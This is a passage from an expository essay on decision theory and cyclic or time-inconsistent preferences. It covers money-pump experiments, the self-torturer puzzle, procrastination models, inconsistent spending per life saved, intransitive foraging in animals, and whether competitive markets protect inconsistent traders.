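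The larger total also counts some shoppers whose purchases reveal no cycle. Suppose someone buys two loaves of bread when bread costs $2 a loaf and one loaf when it costs $1. They spend $5, and could have spent $4 by buying the two loaves when bread was cheaper, so their total is $1. Perhaps they had guests in the first week. Their purchases are consistent with preferring two loaves to one, because the $1 they spent in the second week would not have bought two.

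None of these measures records money that anyone took. To collect the $2 in the coffee and honey example, an arbitrageur would need to start with the first basket in stock, know what the shopper was going to buy, and store and trade the goods at no cost. The shopper would also have to buy from her instead of from the supermarket. The shopper would pay $10 for the two baskets either way. The arbitrageur would buy the cheaper basket from the supermarket each week, so the supermarket's takings would fall from $10 to $8 and she would gain the $2 difference.

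The shopper may still have wasted $2 by buying the baskets in the wrong order, but only if it made no difference which basket they had in which week. Someone who wanted honey for a recipe in the first week got something for the money. Shoppers can also waste money this way without having cyclic preferences. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* considers shoppers who choose sensibly but go by out-of-date prices. If honey was cheap last week, a shopper who goes by last week's prices would buy more of it this week, just after it had become expensive. They could avoid the waste by checking the current prices, without changing their preferences.

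An arbitrageur would need less information than the two-week example suggests. The same paper shows that if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, she can earn as much in the long run by knowing how often each set of prices and each basket occurs as by foreseeing every purchase. But she would still have to pay for storage and transport, and a margin of a dollar on a basket of groceries wouldn't cover much of either.

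### Which conditions the experimenters supplied

The arbitrage experiments met all five conditions for an actual loss. The goods were gambles, which subjects could hand back before anyone played them. Chu and Chu repeated their offers until the subject became consistent, while Berg and his co-authors ran one round for each reversal and then started again. The experimenters knew which trades to make because the subjects had just told them their preferences and prices, and the experimenters covered the trading costs themselves.

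The experiments also made subjects accept the trades, so a subject could stop the losses only by giving different answers, and most did so within about three rounds. Outside the laboratory, a customer can refuse a trade. Most people who reversed their preferences in Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's study had put a high price on a bet but preferred a smaller sum of money to the bet itself, so many of them would probably have refused the first trade.

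## Losing by one's own sequence of choices, with no exploiter

In the arbitrage experiments, the experimenters worked out which trades would take money from a subject. An agent can also lose through its own sequence of choices (self-pumping), with nobody selecting the offers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between them.

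The taxi driver doesn't need to know what his passenger prefers. All three cities are always available, so the passenger can choose the next step of the cycle himself, whereas in the random-offer model he has to wait for it to be offered. But any exit option is always available too, so he will stop travelling if he prefers, say, Oakland to all three. Until he stops, he loses both the fares, which go to the driver, and his time, which nobody gains.

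Most familiar cases of self-pumping are harder to classify than this one, because a person without cyclic preferences can also end up worse off if their preferences change over time or if they never compared two of their options.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. The blog post *Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) summarizes the set-up. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between adjacent ones. Once a week he can compare all the settings. He must then return to his current setting and decide whether to go up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000, but he can never go back down.

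The man takes the money every week because he cannot feel any single increase. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain. He would gladly repay all of it to return to 0.

His preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 with $10,000 to setting 0 with nothing, setting 2 with $20,000 to setting 1 with $10,000, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. As with the coffee drinker who can't taste one lump of sugar, many differences too small to notice add up to a large one. The man's preferences don't change along the way, and he could state all of them before the first week.

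He never returns to setting 0, however, and he has $10 million that he wouldn't have had there. His outcome is therefore worse by his own ranking but not strictly dominated. It would be dominated if he paid the whole $10 million to return to 0, because he would then have only what he began with, after 19 years of worsening pain.

The dial has the same effect as an exploiter, because its settings come in the one order that leads the man to the top. He would refuse a jump from 0 to 1,000 if that were his only offer. He also gets an offer every week, and trading costs don't deter him because he is paid for each step. He can turn the dial up but not down, which is enough to harm him but keeps him from repeating the cycle.

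Someone pays the man in Quinn's story, but in ordinary life the reward can come from the activity itself. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn as saying that most of us are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will. He suggests that smoking and idleness may work the same way. Such choices come up every day, so the conditions for this kind of loss are common. But people who overeat can weigh themselves to detect changes too small to see in a mirror, and they can lose some of the weight again.

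### Why looking ahead doesn't help him

An agent that foresees a dealer's offers can escape the standard money pump by stopping early. The self-torturer can't escape this way if he knows how many offers are coming. Suppose he gets one offer a week for 1,000 weeks. In the last week, he will go up one setting, wherever he is. So in the week before, he is choosing between finishing one setting higher and finishing two settings higher, and he prefers the second. In every earlier week, he is likewise in effect choosing between two adjacent final settings, so he goes up 1,000 times even though he knows from the start where he will finish.

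He gets another offer after each refusal, as he would from Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter. If a refusal instead ended the offers for good, foresight would help him. Suppose he would accept a jump of up to 100 settings for the corresponding money, but nothing larger. At setting 899, he would know that one more step would lead him to 1,000, a jump of 101, so he would stop. At 798, he would stop because one more step would lead him to 899. The other stopping points follow at intervals of 101, down to 91. Starting from 0, he would stop at 91 with $910,000.

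### What philosophers say he should do

Quinn's remedy is for the man to pick an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, explains why this conflicts with the standard theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue one's ends. On that theory, it is irrational to pass up something you would prefer to get, all things considered. If the man plans to stop at 91, he can still go on to 92 when he gets there, and he would prefer to stop at 92. The same argument then counts against stopping at 92.

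In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) first asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. This offers the man a possible reason to stop at 91, as he planned. He has learned nothing since making the plan, because he already knew then that he would prefer 92 once he reached 91. But he had no particular reason to choose 91 over 92 in the first place, so it is unclear why his old plan should outweigh his present preference.

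Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that every advance is better by the self-torturer's preferences, but argues that the self-torturer sometimes ought not to advance. This avoids having to find an error in any of those preferences, but it requires a further condition that some steps fail to meet. That condition has to distinguish between steps even though adjacent ones are almost exactly alike.

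Andreou considers how the man rates each outcome on its own, as well as his preferences between outcomes. The man finds some settings acceptable and others terrible. Even if his preferences are cyclic, he has made a mistake if he ends up with something terrible when he could have had something acceptable. This explains what is wrong with finishing at setting 1,000, but it gives him no exact place to stop, because no single step takes him from acceptable to terrible.

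The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) reported a talk on a paper by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who consider this vagueness central to the puzzle. The man wants a life without serious pain, but this aim is too vague to fix a last acceptable setting. It can require him to stop somewhere without requiring him to stop at any particular setting. The worry is that if he is allowed to take each step, nothing seems to prevent him from taking them all.

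We could instead deny that the man's preferences are as Quinn describes them. If he would give up $10 million to undo 1,000 steps, then the steps must do him more than $10,000 worth of harm on average, so at least one of them was a bad bargain. Although settings 500 and 501 feel the same to him, he might detect the harm indirectly, by finding that 501 feels worse than 480 but 500 doesn't. On this view, his mistake is failing to compare the settings properly. But the calculation assumes that he can put a consistent price on the pain at each setting, which someone with cyclic preferences can't do.

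### Putting off a task

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example in which preferences change with time. A person has four weeks to write a report and must miss a Saturday film to do it. The films get better each week, so writing the report means giving up 3 units of enjoyment in the first week, 5 in the second, 8 in the third and 13 in the fourth. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week the person writes it, so we can leave it out.

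The person is present-biased, which means that they give the present extra weight over every later time. With ordinary discounting left out, they value a plan as follows:

value of a plan = u(now) + β × (the sum of u over all later periods)

Here u is how good or bad each period is for the person, and β is a number below 1. In the example β is 1/2, so the person counts anything bad in a future period as half as bad.

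Two people can have this bias but differ in what they expect of themselves. A naive agent wrongly predicts its own later choices, because it assumes that it will keep today's preferences. A foresighted agent, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call sophisticated, knows that it will be just as biased next week. Their comparisons are as follows:

| Week | Cost of acting now | Naive agent | Foresighted agent |
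|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Expects to act in week 2, at a cost of 5/2 = 2.5, so it waits | Expects to act in week 2, at a cost of 5/2 = 2.5, so it waits |
| 2 | 5 | Expects to act in week 3, at a cost of 8/2 = 4, so it waits | Knows it would otherwise act in week 4, at a cost of 13/2 = 6.5, so it acts |
| 3 | 8 | Expects to act in week 4, at a cost of 13/2 = 6.5, so it waits | Would wait for the same reason |
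| 4 | 13 | Must act | Would have to act |

The naive agent loses 13, the foresighted agent loses 5, and an agent with no bias would lose 3 by doing the task in the first week. In week 2, the naive agent delays again because it thinks it will do the task in week 3, while the foresighted agent does the task then because it sees that a second delay would lead to a third.

The naive agent's preferences are consistent in any given week, but its choices from different weeks look like a cycle when put together. In week 1, it would most like to act in week 2, then week 1, week 3 and week 4, at costs of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6.5. As the weeks pass, it chooses week 2 over week 1, week 3 over week 2, and week 4 over week 3, although in week 1 it preferred acting immediately to acting in week 4. Unlike the self-torturer, it never has all these preferences at once. It loses because its preferences change over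 time and it fails to foresee the change.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that most people change their minds in this way. In February, nearly everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most of us would put the work off.

### How much delay can cost

A small bias can lead to a large loss if the agent acts on it often enough. For example, suppose a task costs 10 in the first week and 10% more each week after that, and the agent discounts all future costs by only 10%. Waiting a week makes the cost seem 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as large, so a naive agent always expects to gain slightly by waiting. If the deadline is in week 21, it does the task then, at a cost of about 67. A foresighted agent with the same bias would never wait more than a week, because a two-week delay would make the cost seem 1.21 × 0.9, or about 1.09, times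 as large. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this result. When costs come before rewards, even a tiny bias can cause a naive agent severe losses, but a foresighted agent's loss shrinks towards zero as the bias does.

The naive agent in the film example gains something by waiting, since it enjoys the first three films. O'Donoghue and Rabin also give an example in which the agent's choice is strictly dominated. A task done in the first, second or third period has an immediate cost of 0, 5 or 1 and a later reward of 1, 8 or 0, respectively. To an agent that halves the value of future costs and rewards, acting in the first period is worth 1/2. The naive agent waits, because acting in the second period looks better, at (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. In the second period, however, the cost is immediate, so acting is worth only 8/2 − 5 = −1. Waiting is worth −1/2, so the agent waits again. In the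 third period it incurs a cost of 1 for no reward, when acting in the first period would have given it a reward of 1 at no cost.

Foresight can make matters worse when the pleasure comes first. Suppose the person has a free ticket for just one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them. An unbiased person waits for the last film. A naive agent plans to do the same but uses the ticket on the third, because 8 now is worth more to it than half of 13. A foresighted agent knows it would do this, so in week 2 it would choose 5 now over half of 8. It foresees that choice as well, so it sees the worst film in week 1, choosing 3 now over half of 5.

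In all these examples, the calendar supplies the repeated offers. Each week the agent can act or wait, but it can't commit itself to acting next week. The options also arrive in an order that suits the bias, since each delay looks like a small saving. The agent can't trade its lost weeks back, so it loses once per task and has no circuit to repeat. The problem can return with every new task that is unpleasant now and useful later. (Firms can also write contracts that profit from it.)

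Experience might turn naive agents into foresighted ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin see some merit in this idea, but note that people can know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects and still be too optimistic about the current one. The subjects in the arbitrage experiments had an easier lesson to learn, because they faced the same kind of trade again within minutes. Some people clearly foresee their own weakness, since they join savings clubs that restrict what they can do later, and a fully naive person would see no need for such restrictions. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people have elements of both naivety and foresight.

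### Paying different prices for a life

Yudkowsky's third example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. The example involves no changing preference or series of tempting steps. Robert could buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three lives, pay $1 million for a liver transplant and save one, or train nurses in hygiene for $10,000 and save about 100. These options cost roughly $33,000, $1 million and $100 per life.

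Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, each of which would have saved three lives. He has made a dominated choice, since he has saved one life with money that could have saved 30. Yudkowsky argues that if no single price per life fits all of Robert's decisions, he could save more lives by spending the same money differently. The rule has exceptions for large purchases. If Robert has $4 million left, he can't spend $5 million to save 15 lives, and may have to spend the $4 million on saving eight, at a higher price per life.

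This story doesn't require Robert to have cyclic preferences. If he compared the transplant with the ten machines, he would choose the machines, so his mistake is that he doesn't compare them. He may be under some pressure not to. Yudkowsky takes the character from an experiment published in 2000, in which Robert had to choose between a transplant for a five-year-old boy and other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry with him for even considering the question.

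*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) shows how widely such prices vary in practice. It compiles published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

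In a 1996 chapter, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham estimated the loss of life from this variation, using the 185 measures for which they had national figures. Tengs gives the results in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved about 1,230,000 years if it had all gone to the most cost-effective measures. In one of her examples, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. At those prices, moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would gain 192 years of life and lose about three days.

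### Whose money it was

Robert has one budget and one aim, but nobody was choosing between spending on the newborns and spending on the phosphorus plants. Different people pay for hospital care, car safety and pollution control, and different agencies regulate them. Tengs counts costs to society as a whole and doesn't separate public spending from private. A high price in one area and a low price in another may therefore come from two decision-makers who are each consistent. Similarly, the combined offers of Ann, Ben and Cleo formed a cycle, although none of them had cyclic preferences.

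The 1996 chapter put the potential gain at 60,200 lives a year. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) reports that less than 2% of that gain could come from reallocating the Environmental Protection Agency's resources within the agency. Most of it required moving money between decision-makers or came from outside pollution control, and medical measures alone accounted for over half. The total therefore doesn't measure how much any one agency loses by being inconsistent. It does suggest that decision-makers could save more lives by pooling their budgets, if they could agree to do so.

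Some of the money to be reallocated may never have been spent. Heinzerling found that the EPA had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the chapter, yet Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as unimplemented. They must therefore have treated at least 59 unimplemented rules as if someone were following them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts they had consulted, some measures might be partly in use without a regulation. Heinzerling thinks it unlikely that firms would volunteer for controls this expensive. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), she also rejects Graham's claim that regulation commits "statistical murder", saying that nothing in the two studies supports it.

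The prices may also differ because the measures have different benefits. Controlling a toxin can prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect rivers and wildlife, but the studies count only years of human life. They also discount future years by 5% a year. Heinzerling calculates that the last of 42 years of life saved then counts as about an eighth of a year, which makes preventing slow-developing cancers look expensive. An agency that pays more for a measure that provides clean water as well as longer lives may be consistent, just as the shopper who needed honey for a recipe may not have wasted any money.

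A hospital or agency that pays inconsistent prices per life saved from a single budget meets the conditions for a loss every year, because money can move freely between its programmes and each new budget repeats the choice. No exploiter has to arrange the options, because the loss comes from approving each programme without looking at the others. The hospital or agency can end the loss by listing its programmes by cost per life saved and moving money to the cheapest. A similar list of settings would not help the self-torturer, because he already compares them every week.

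## Animals whose food choices form cycles

Foraging animals also make long series of choices that nobody arranges, and biologists have looked for cycles in those choices. They infer an animal's preferences from how often it takes one food over another. Few animals choose the same way every time, so biologists can test two versions of transitivity. Suppose an animal takes A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to take A over C at least half the time, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%. An animal that takes A over C 60% of the time fails the strong test, but its preferences don't form a cycle, because that would require it to take C more often than A.

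### Bees, jays and other species

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), the biologist Sharoni Shafir offered 15 bees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other twelve chose consistently.

Shafir used the cycles to test how bees compare flowers. A bee's preferences can form a cycle if it compares depth with depth and volume with volume, but not if it gives each flower a single value and picks the higher one. The candidate in the 1955 example forms his cycle in a similar way, by weighing prestige against salary afresh for each pair of jobs. The twelve consistent bees could have used either method.

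A later experiment tested twelve wild gray jays, which store food for the winter, in Algonquin Park, Ontario. The birds had to hop into a wire tube to collect raisins, and going further in presumably felt more dangerous. Option a was one raisin 28 cm into the tube, b was two raisins at 42 cm, and c was three raisins at 56 cm. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

| Pair | Average share of choices for the nearer food | Range across the 12 jays |
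|---|---|---|
| a or b | 71% | 56–86% |
| b or c | 82% | 72–100% |
| a or c | 48% | 32–60% |

Every jay preferred a to b and b to c, but none showed a clear preference for a over c. Five took c more often than a. For three of them, the difference would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for testing twelve birds. Bateson (2002) cites both jays and bees as violating weak as well as strong transitivity, but most of the jays' choices between a and c look more like indifference than a preference for c. An exploiter could still profit by offering the swap from a to c free, waiting for the jay to accept, and charging for the other two swaps.

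The clearest cycle comes from the nematode worm *C. elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the first of three odours to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the cycle came from pooling results from worms with consistent but different rankings. But they found the cycle by searching through combinations of odours and then adjusting the doses. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, the worms chose between foods as if they were maximizing utility.

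Other results depend on the animal's condition or experience. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey whose food choices formed several cycles when she was full. She made only two choices for most pairs, so some of the cycles may have arisen by chance. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites an earlier study of wasps that chose mainly by the amount of food at first and later by its location, which made their choices intransitive. These wasps may never have had all the preferences in the cycle at once.

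Many experiments have found no cycles. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies ranked inbred lines of females consistently and had more offspring by following that ranking. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violation of transitivity when rewards differed in volume or in probability. However, each mouse experiment varied only one feature, which gives an animal that compares options feature by feature little opportunity to form a cycle. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations as relatively scarce in both human and animal data.

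### A dangerous food as insurance

Some biologists argue that natural selection can favour these cycles. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal maximizing its fitness can choose intransitively, because an option it doesn't take now may protect it against a run of bad luck later.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An animal has two days to store two units of food, and will starve in winter if it fails. It can go out once a day and stays in its burrow once it has enough. Food A always yields one unit, but the animal has a 10% chance of being caught by a predator. Food B is safe to collect, but yields two units half the time and nothing otherwise. Food C always yields two units, but the animal has a 15% chance of being caught. Only two of the foods are available, and they are the same two on both days.

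| Foods available | Best plan | Best plan that starts with the other food |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A on both days: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% survival | B, then B again if it fails: 75% |
| B and C | B, then C if B fails: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 92.5% | C once: 85% |
| A and C | C once: 85% | A on both days: 81% |

On the first day, the animal should therefore take A over B, B over C, and C over A. B is a good gamble if C will be there the next day, because the animal can still get the two units it needs. It's a bad gamble if the only other food is A, because one unit won't be enough.

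The right choice also depends on the animal's state (how much it has stored and how many days remain). If it takes B on the first day and finds nothing, it should take C over B on the second, because C gives it an 85% chance of survival and B only 50%. Someone who didn't know how much the animal had stored would think its preference had reversed.

### Foods that show what will be available next

In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) model an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain, and its choices form cycles even though its state doesn't change. According to the University of Bristol's press release, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model assumes that the options available now indicate what is likely to be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle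 from the others.

*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) describes a simplified version. Food A yields 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to handle (the unit of time is arbitrary), B yields 8 and takes 5, and C yields 18 and takes 10. The animal must finish one food before starting another. A and C disappear after one minute whether or not the animal takes them, while B, if present, remains available. A food that is absent at the start never appears.

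We can compare what the animal gets over 20 minutes:

- If A and B are present, taking A yields 20, while taking B four times yields 32. The animal should take B.
- If B and C are present, taking C and then B twice yields 18 + 16 = 34, which is better than 32 from B alone. It should take C.
- If A and C are present, taking C yields 18 and leaves nothing to eat for the last ten minutes. Taking A yields 20, so it should take A.

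The animal prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. C is the best food per minute, but its value depends on what the animal can eat afterwards, and the animal learns this from whether B is present. Adding B to a choice between A and C therefore changes the best choice from A to C, even though the animal doesn't take B first.

The animal loses nothing by choosing this way, because it gets the most energy available in each situation. To exploit it, a dealer would have to change the situation after each choice. Suppose the animal is about to eat A. The dealer offers B, and the animal gives up A and one unit of energy because it expects B to remain available. He then offers C, which the animal takes for another unit because it expects to return to B. Finally, he removes B and offers A again for a third unit. The animal is back where it started with three units less, but only because B disappeared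 when the animal had learned to expect it to stay. Gustafsson wouldn't count this loss as evidence of irrationality, because the dealer knew more than the animal.

The jays' cycle didn't make them worse off in the experiment either. A jay that takes a over b, b over c and c over a gets one of each option, for a total of six raisins and 126 cm of tube. The reverse choices would give it the same total. A jay that always took the nearer food would travel 98 cm for four raisins, and one that always took the larger food would travel 154 cm for eight. None of these patterns gives more raisins than another without more travel.

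### Whether the animals' preferences are really cyclic

The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), objected that the choices in the 2014 model only seem to violate transitivity, because there are more than three options. Huneman and Martens develop this objection with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. You accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but when he offers cocaine as well, you decide to stay at home. You have learned something about your host from the second offer, so tea at his house is no longer the option you accepted, and your original preference for tea over staying at home hasn't reversed.

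The forager is also choosing between everything it can get in 20 minutes. Huneman and Martens list the options as C followed by two helpings of B (34 units), four helpings of B (32), A (20), or C followed by nothing (18). This ranking is consistent. We can also rank the plans in the survival example consistently, by the chance of surviving.

I think the objection is right about the models. The animal in each model maximizes a single quantity, so its preferences between complete plans can't form a cycle. The objection is harder to apply to the bees and jays, because nobody has shown that they expected different future foods when they saw different pairs. We could explain away any cycle by adding enough detail to the options. Huneman and Martens similarly warn that when irrational choices are explained as a side effect of a rule that usually works well, critics could dismiss the explanation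 as ad hoc unless quantitative models and evidence support it.

Researchers can sometimes check for factors that a description of the options leaves out, such as how much an animal needs food. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* re-examines another experiment, in which two groups of gray jays chose differently between the same options after different earlier experiences. Birds in one group had already collected about 62 raisins each and birds in the other about 25, so the groups may have differed in how much they needed more food. This explanation works less well for the jays in the tube experiment, because the experimenter varied the order of the three tests so that no pair consistently came last, when the birds had the most food stored.

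The biologist Tanya Latty suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals on foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. If cycles appeared only when the presence of one food predicted the availability of another, that would be evidence that the animals' choices take future availability into account. She also pointed out that wild animals rarely see all their options at once. They usually decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking, so choosing between two foods side by side may be unusual for them.

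### What a habitat lacks

Two of the five conditions for a loss are usually missing in the wild. Food is rarely exchangeable, because an animal eats it or stores it, and nobody selects the offers to fit the animal's preferences. As in the random-offer model, the next food it finds may be one it doesn't want or one it prefers to everything in its cycle. Trading costs hardly matter, because the animal has nobody to trade with. Offers do repeat, and animals keep accepting them. Each jay in the tube experiment made 150 choices and would have left with about 275 raisins on average.

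Competitors could in principle create the conditions under which cyclic preferences cause losses, but stealing food is easier. *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* notes that jays evolved among rivals that raid their food stores, and developed ways to protect those stores. Theft works whether or not the owner's preferences are cyclic. A predator gains by knowing where its prey will feed, and it could predict this at least as well from consistent preferences as from cyclic ones.

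People can select the offers, however, as experimenters did in *Irrational choice and the value of information*. Starlings in that study preferred an option that told them early whether food was coming, even though it gave them less food. They understood the odds, because when they could choose directly between the signals, they took the one that guaranteed food over signals with a 50% chance of it more than 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that starlings value information because they could act on it in the wild. They couldn't act on it in the experiment, so they lost food through a preference that wasn't cyclic.

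Farmers might do something similar with bees. Hemingway explains in *Bees have irrational biases when choosing which flowers to feed on* that adding a poor flower made an intermediate one seem better to bumblebees. Farmers could therefore plant certain flowers near a crop to attract more bees to it. The bees might get less nectar than they could have found elsewhere, but they would keep what they collected, so the farmer couldn't charge them to get it back.

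Feeding sites are easier to exchange than food, because an animal can leave a site and return to it. An animal with cyclic preferences among three sites could waste energy travelling between them, even if nothing exploited it. The bee and jay experiments can't show whether this happens, because the animals were choosing between foods they could carry away.

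## Whether competition protects an inconsistent trader

Consumers, unlike wild animals, meet traders every day. In markets, people can resell goods, they get repeated offers, and trading costs are low. Sellers who want a profit also have a reason to learn what their customers will accept. Some economic theory nevertheless suggests that an inconsistent trader is safe if enough sellers compete for their business.

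*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life, and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs the buyer nothing, because competing sellers charge everyone the same price. But if the buyer believes that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, he can charge the full $10 million.

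### A consumer with one dealer

Laibson's main example is a consumer who starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3, or (3, 2, 1) for short. She is present-biased and counts everything after today at half its value:

value on day 1 = ln c1 + ½ (ln c2 + ln c3)

Here c1, c2 and c3 are the amounts she consumes on days 1, 2 and 3, and the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. On day 2, she will value what is left at ln c2 + ½ ln c3. She is naive, so she wrongly expects to still give days 2 and 3 equal weight on day 2.

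If she can trade with only one arbitrageur, he can profit from her twice. On day 1, she would like to even out days 2 and 3, so he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) in exchange for (3, 2, 1), which is just good enough for her to accept. He keeps 0.17 units. On day 2, she wants more right away, so he offers her 1.84 units that day and 0.92 on day 3 in exchange for her 1.46 on each day, and keeps another 0.16. She ends up with less on every day than if she had never traded.

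The trader pays for a trade on day 1 and pays again to reverse it on day 2. Economists often call this a Dutch book, although it involves no bets. Like the naive agent who puts off a task, she never has cyclic preferences on any one day.

Competition can protect an inconsistent trader only if at least two arbitrageurs want her business on the same day. Meeting a different one each day wouldn't help her. Laibson's model has a series of arbitrageurs, but each is a monopolist who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

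### How rivals remove the profit

Suppose several arbitrageurs bid for her trade on day 1. The monopolist gave her 5.83 units for her 6, so a rival can give her 5.9 and still profit. Another can then give her 5.95. The bidding stops when she gets 6 units for 6, which she takes as (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2, the arbitrageurs compete again for the 3 units she has left, and she takes 2 that day and 1 on day 3.

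| | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the day 1 trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the day 2 trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The trader still changes her mind, but she ends up with what she started with. Under competition, a unit on one day trades for a unit on any other, so trading can't change her total of 6. She can't trade her way to a bundle with less on every day, because it would total less than 6. This holds however badly she predicts what she will want.

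Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a much more general result. They assume a multi-period economy in competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand in every market and everyone does what seems best to them given their beliefs. Consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour. Laibson and Yariv count a series of trades as a Dutch book if it strictly reduces a consumer's endowment, meaning what she started with. They show that no consumer makes such a series of trades in equilibrium, although a monopolist could exploit some of these consumers.

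### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of a plan is a sum of separate terms, one for each period, as in the formula above. A consumer who enjoys today's lunch less because she ate the same thing yesterday doesn't have such preferences. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition, effective consistency, that also protects consumers in a market.

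The theorem also applies only if the market reaches an equilibrium. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that in economies with dynamically inconsistent preferences, perfect foresight can be incompatible with supply equalling demand when everyone does what seems best at the going prices.

The theorem also assumes that consumers have a consistent ranking at any given moment, so it doesn't cover an agent with cyclic preferences. Competition would still make such an agent's swaps cheaper. If a lone dealer charges $1 for swaps that cost him 40 cents, rivals would undercut him until the price fell to 40 cents, and the agent would lose $1.20 per three-swap circuit instead of $3. But it would keep trading, and if the extra dealers made offers three times as frequent, it would lose $3.60 in the time it would have taken to lose $3 to the lone dealer.

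Transaction costs matter for Laibson's consumer too. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that Dutch books are almost always impossible in competitive markets without transaction costs. With such costs, it finds Dutch books plausible, but only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

The three-day example shows why those beliefs matter. Suppose each trade uses up 0.01 units. The naive consumer still makes both trades and ends up with (2.995, 1.99, 0.995), slightly less on every day than she started with, although no arbitrageur has gained anything. A foresighted consumer knows on day 1 that she would reverse the trade on day 2, so she keeps (3, 2, 1). Laibson shows that even a monopolist can't profit from her, because the best he can do is offer her what she already has.

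### Worse off without a Dutch book

In another of Laibson's examples, competition prevents a Dutch book but leaves the consumer worse off. She now starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), which also totals 6. She trades this for (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1 and ends up with (3, 2, 1) after day 2. Overall, she has exchanged half a unit on day 3 for half a unit on day 1, so her endowment hasn't strictly shrunk. Yet by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading at all. On day 1, for instance, her original endowment is worth 1.47 to her and her final consumption only 1.45.

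Foresight doesn't help her this time. A foresighted consumer knows that if she doesn't trade on day 1, she will trade her remaining 3.5 units on day 2 for about 2.33 that day and 1.17 on day 3. That outcome is worth only 1.42 to her on day 1, so she does better to consume 3 units immediately. She would rather keep her original endowment than do either, but she can't while the market is open on day 2.

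A contract that stopped her trading on day 2 would solve the problem. Laibson points out that it would have to allow for unexpected events, that only a foresighted consumer would buy it, and that it would fail if a third party could undo it. Competition makes this last problem worse, since any rival can profit by offering her a way out.

### Sugden's opportunity criterion

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Robert Sugden (2004) defends competitive markets without assuming that people's preferences are consistent even at a single moment. He models an economy in which rational arbitrageurs compete to profit from trading with consumers who are not rational.

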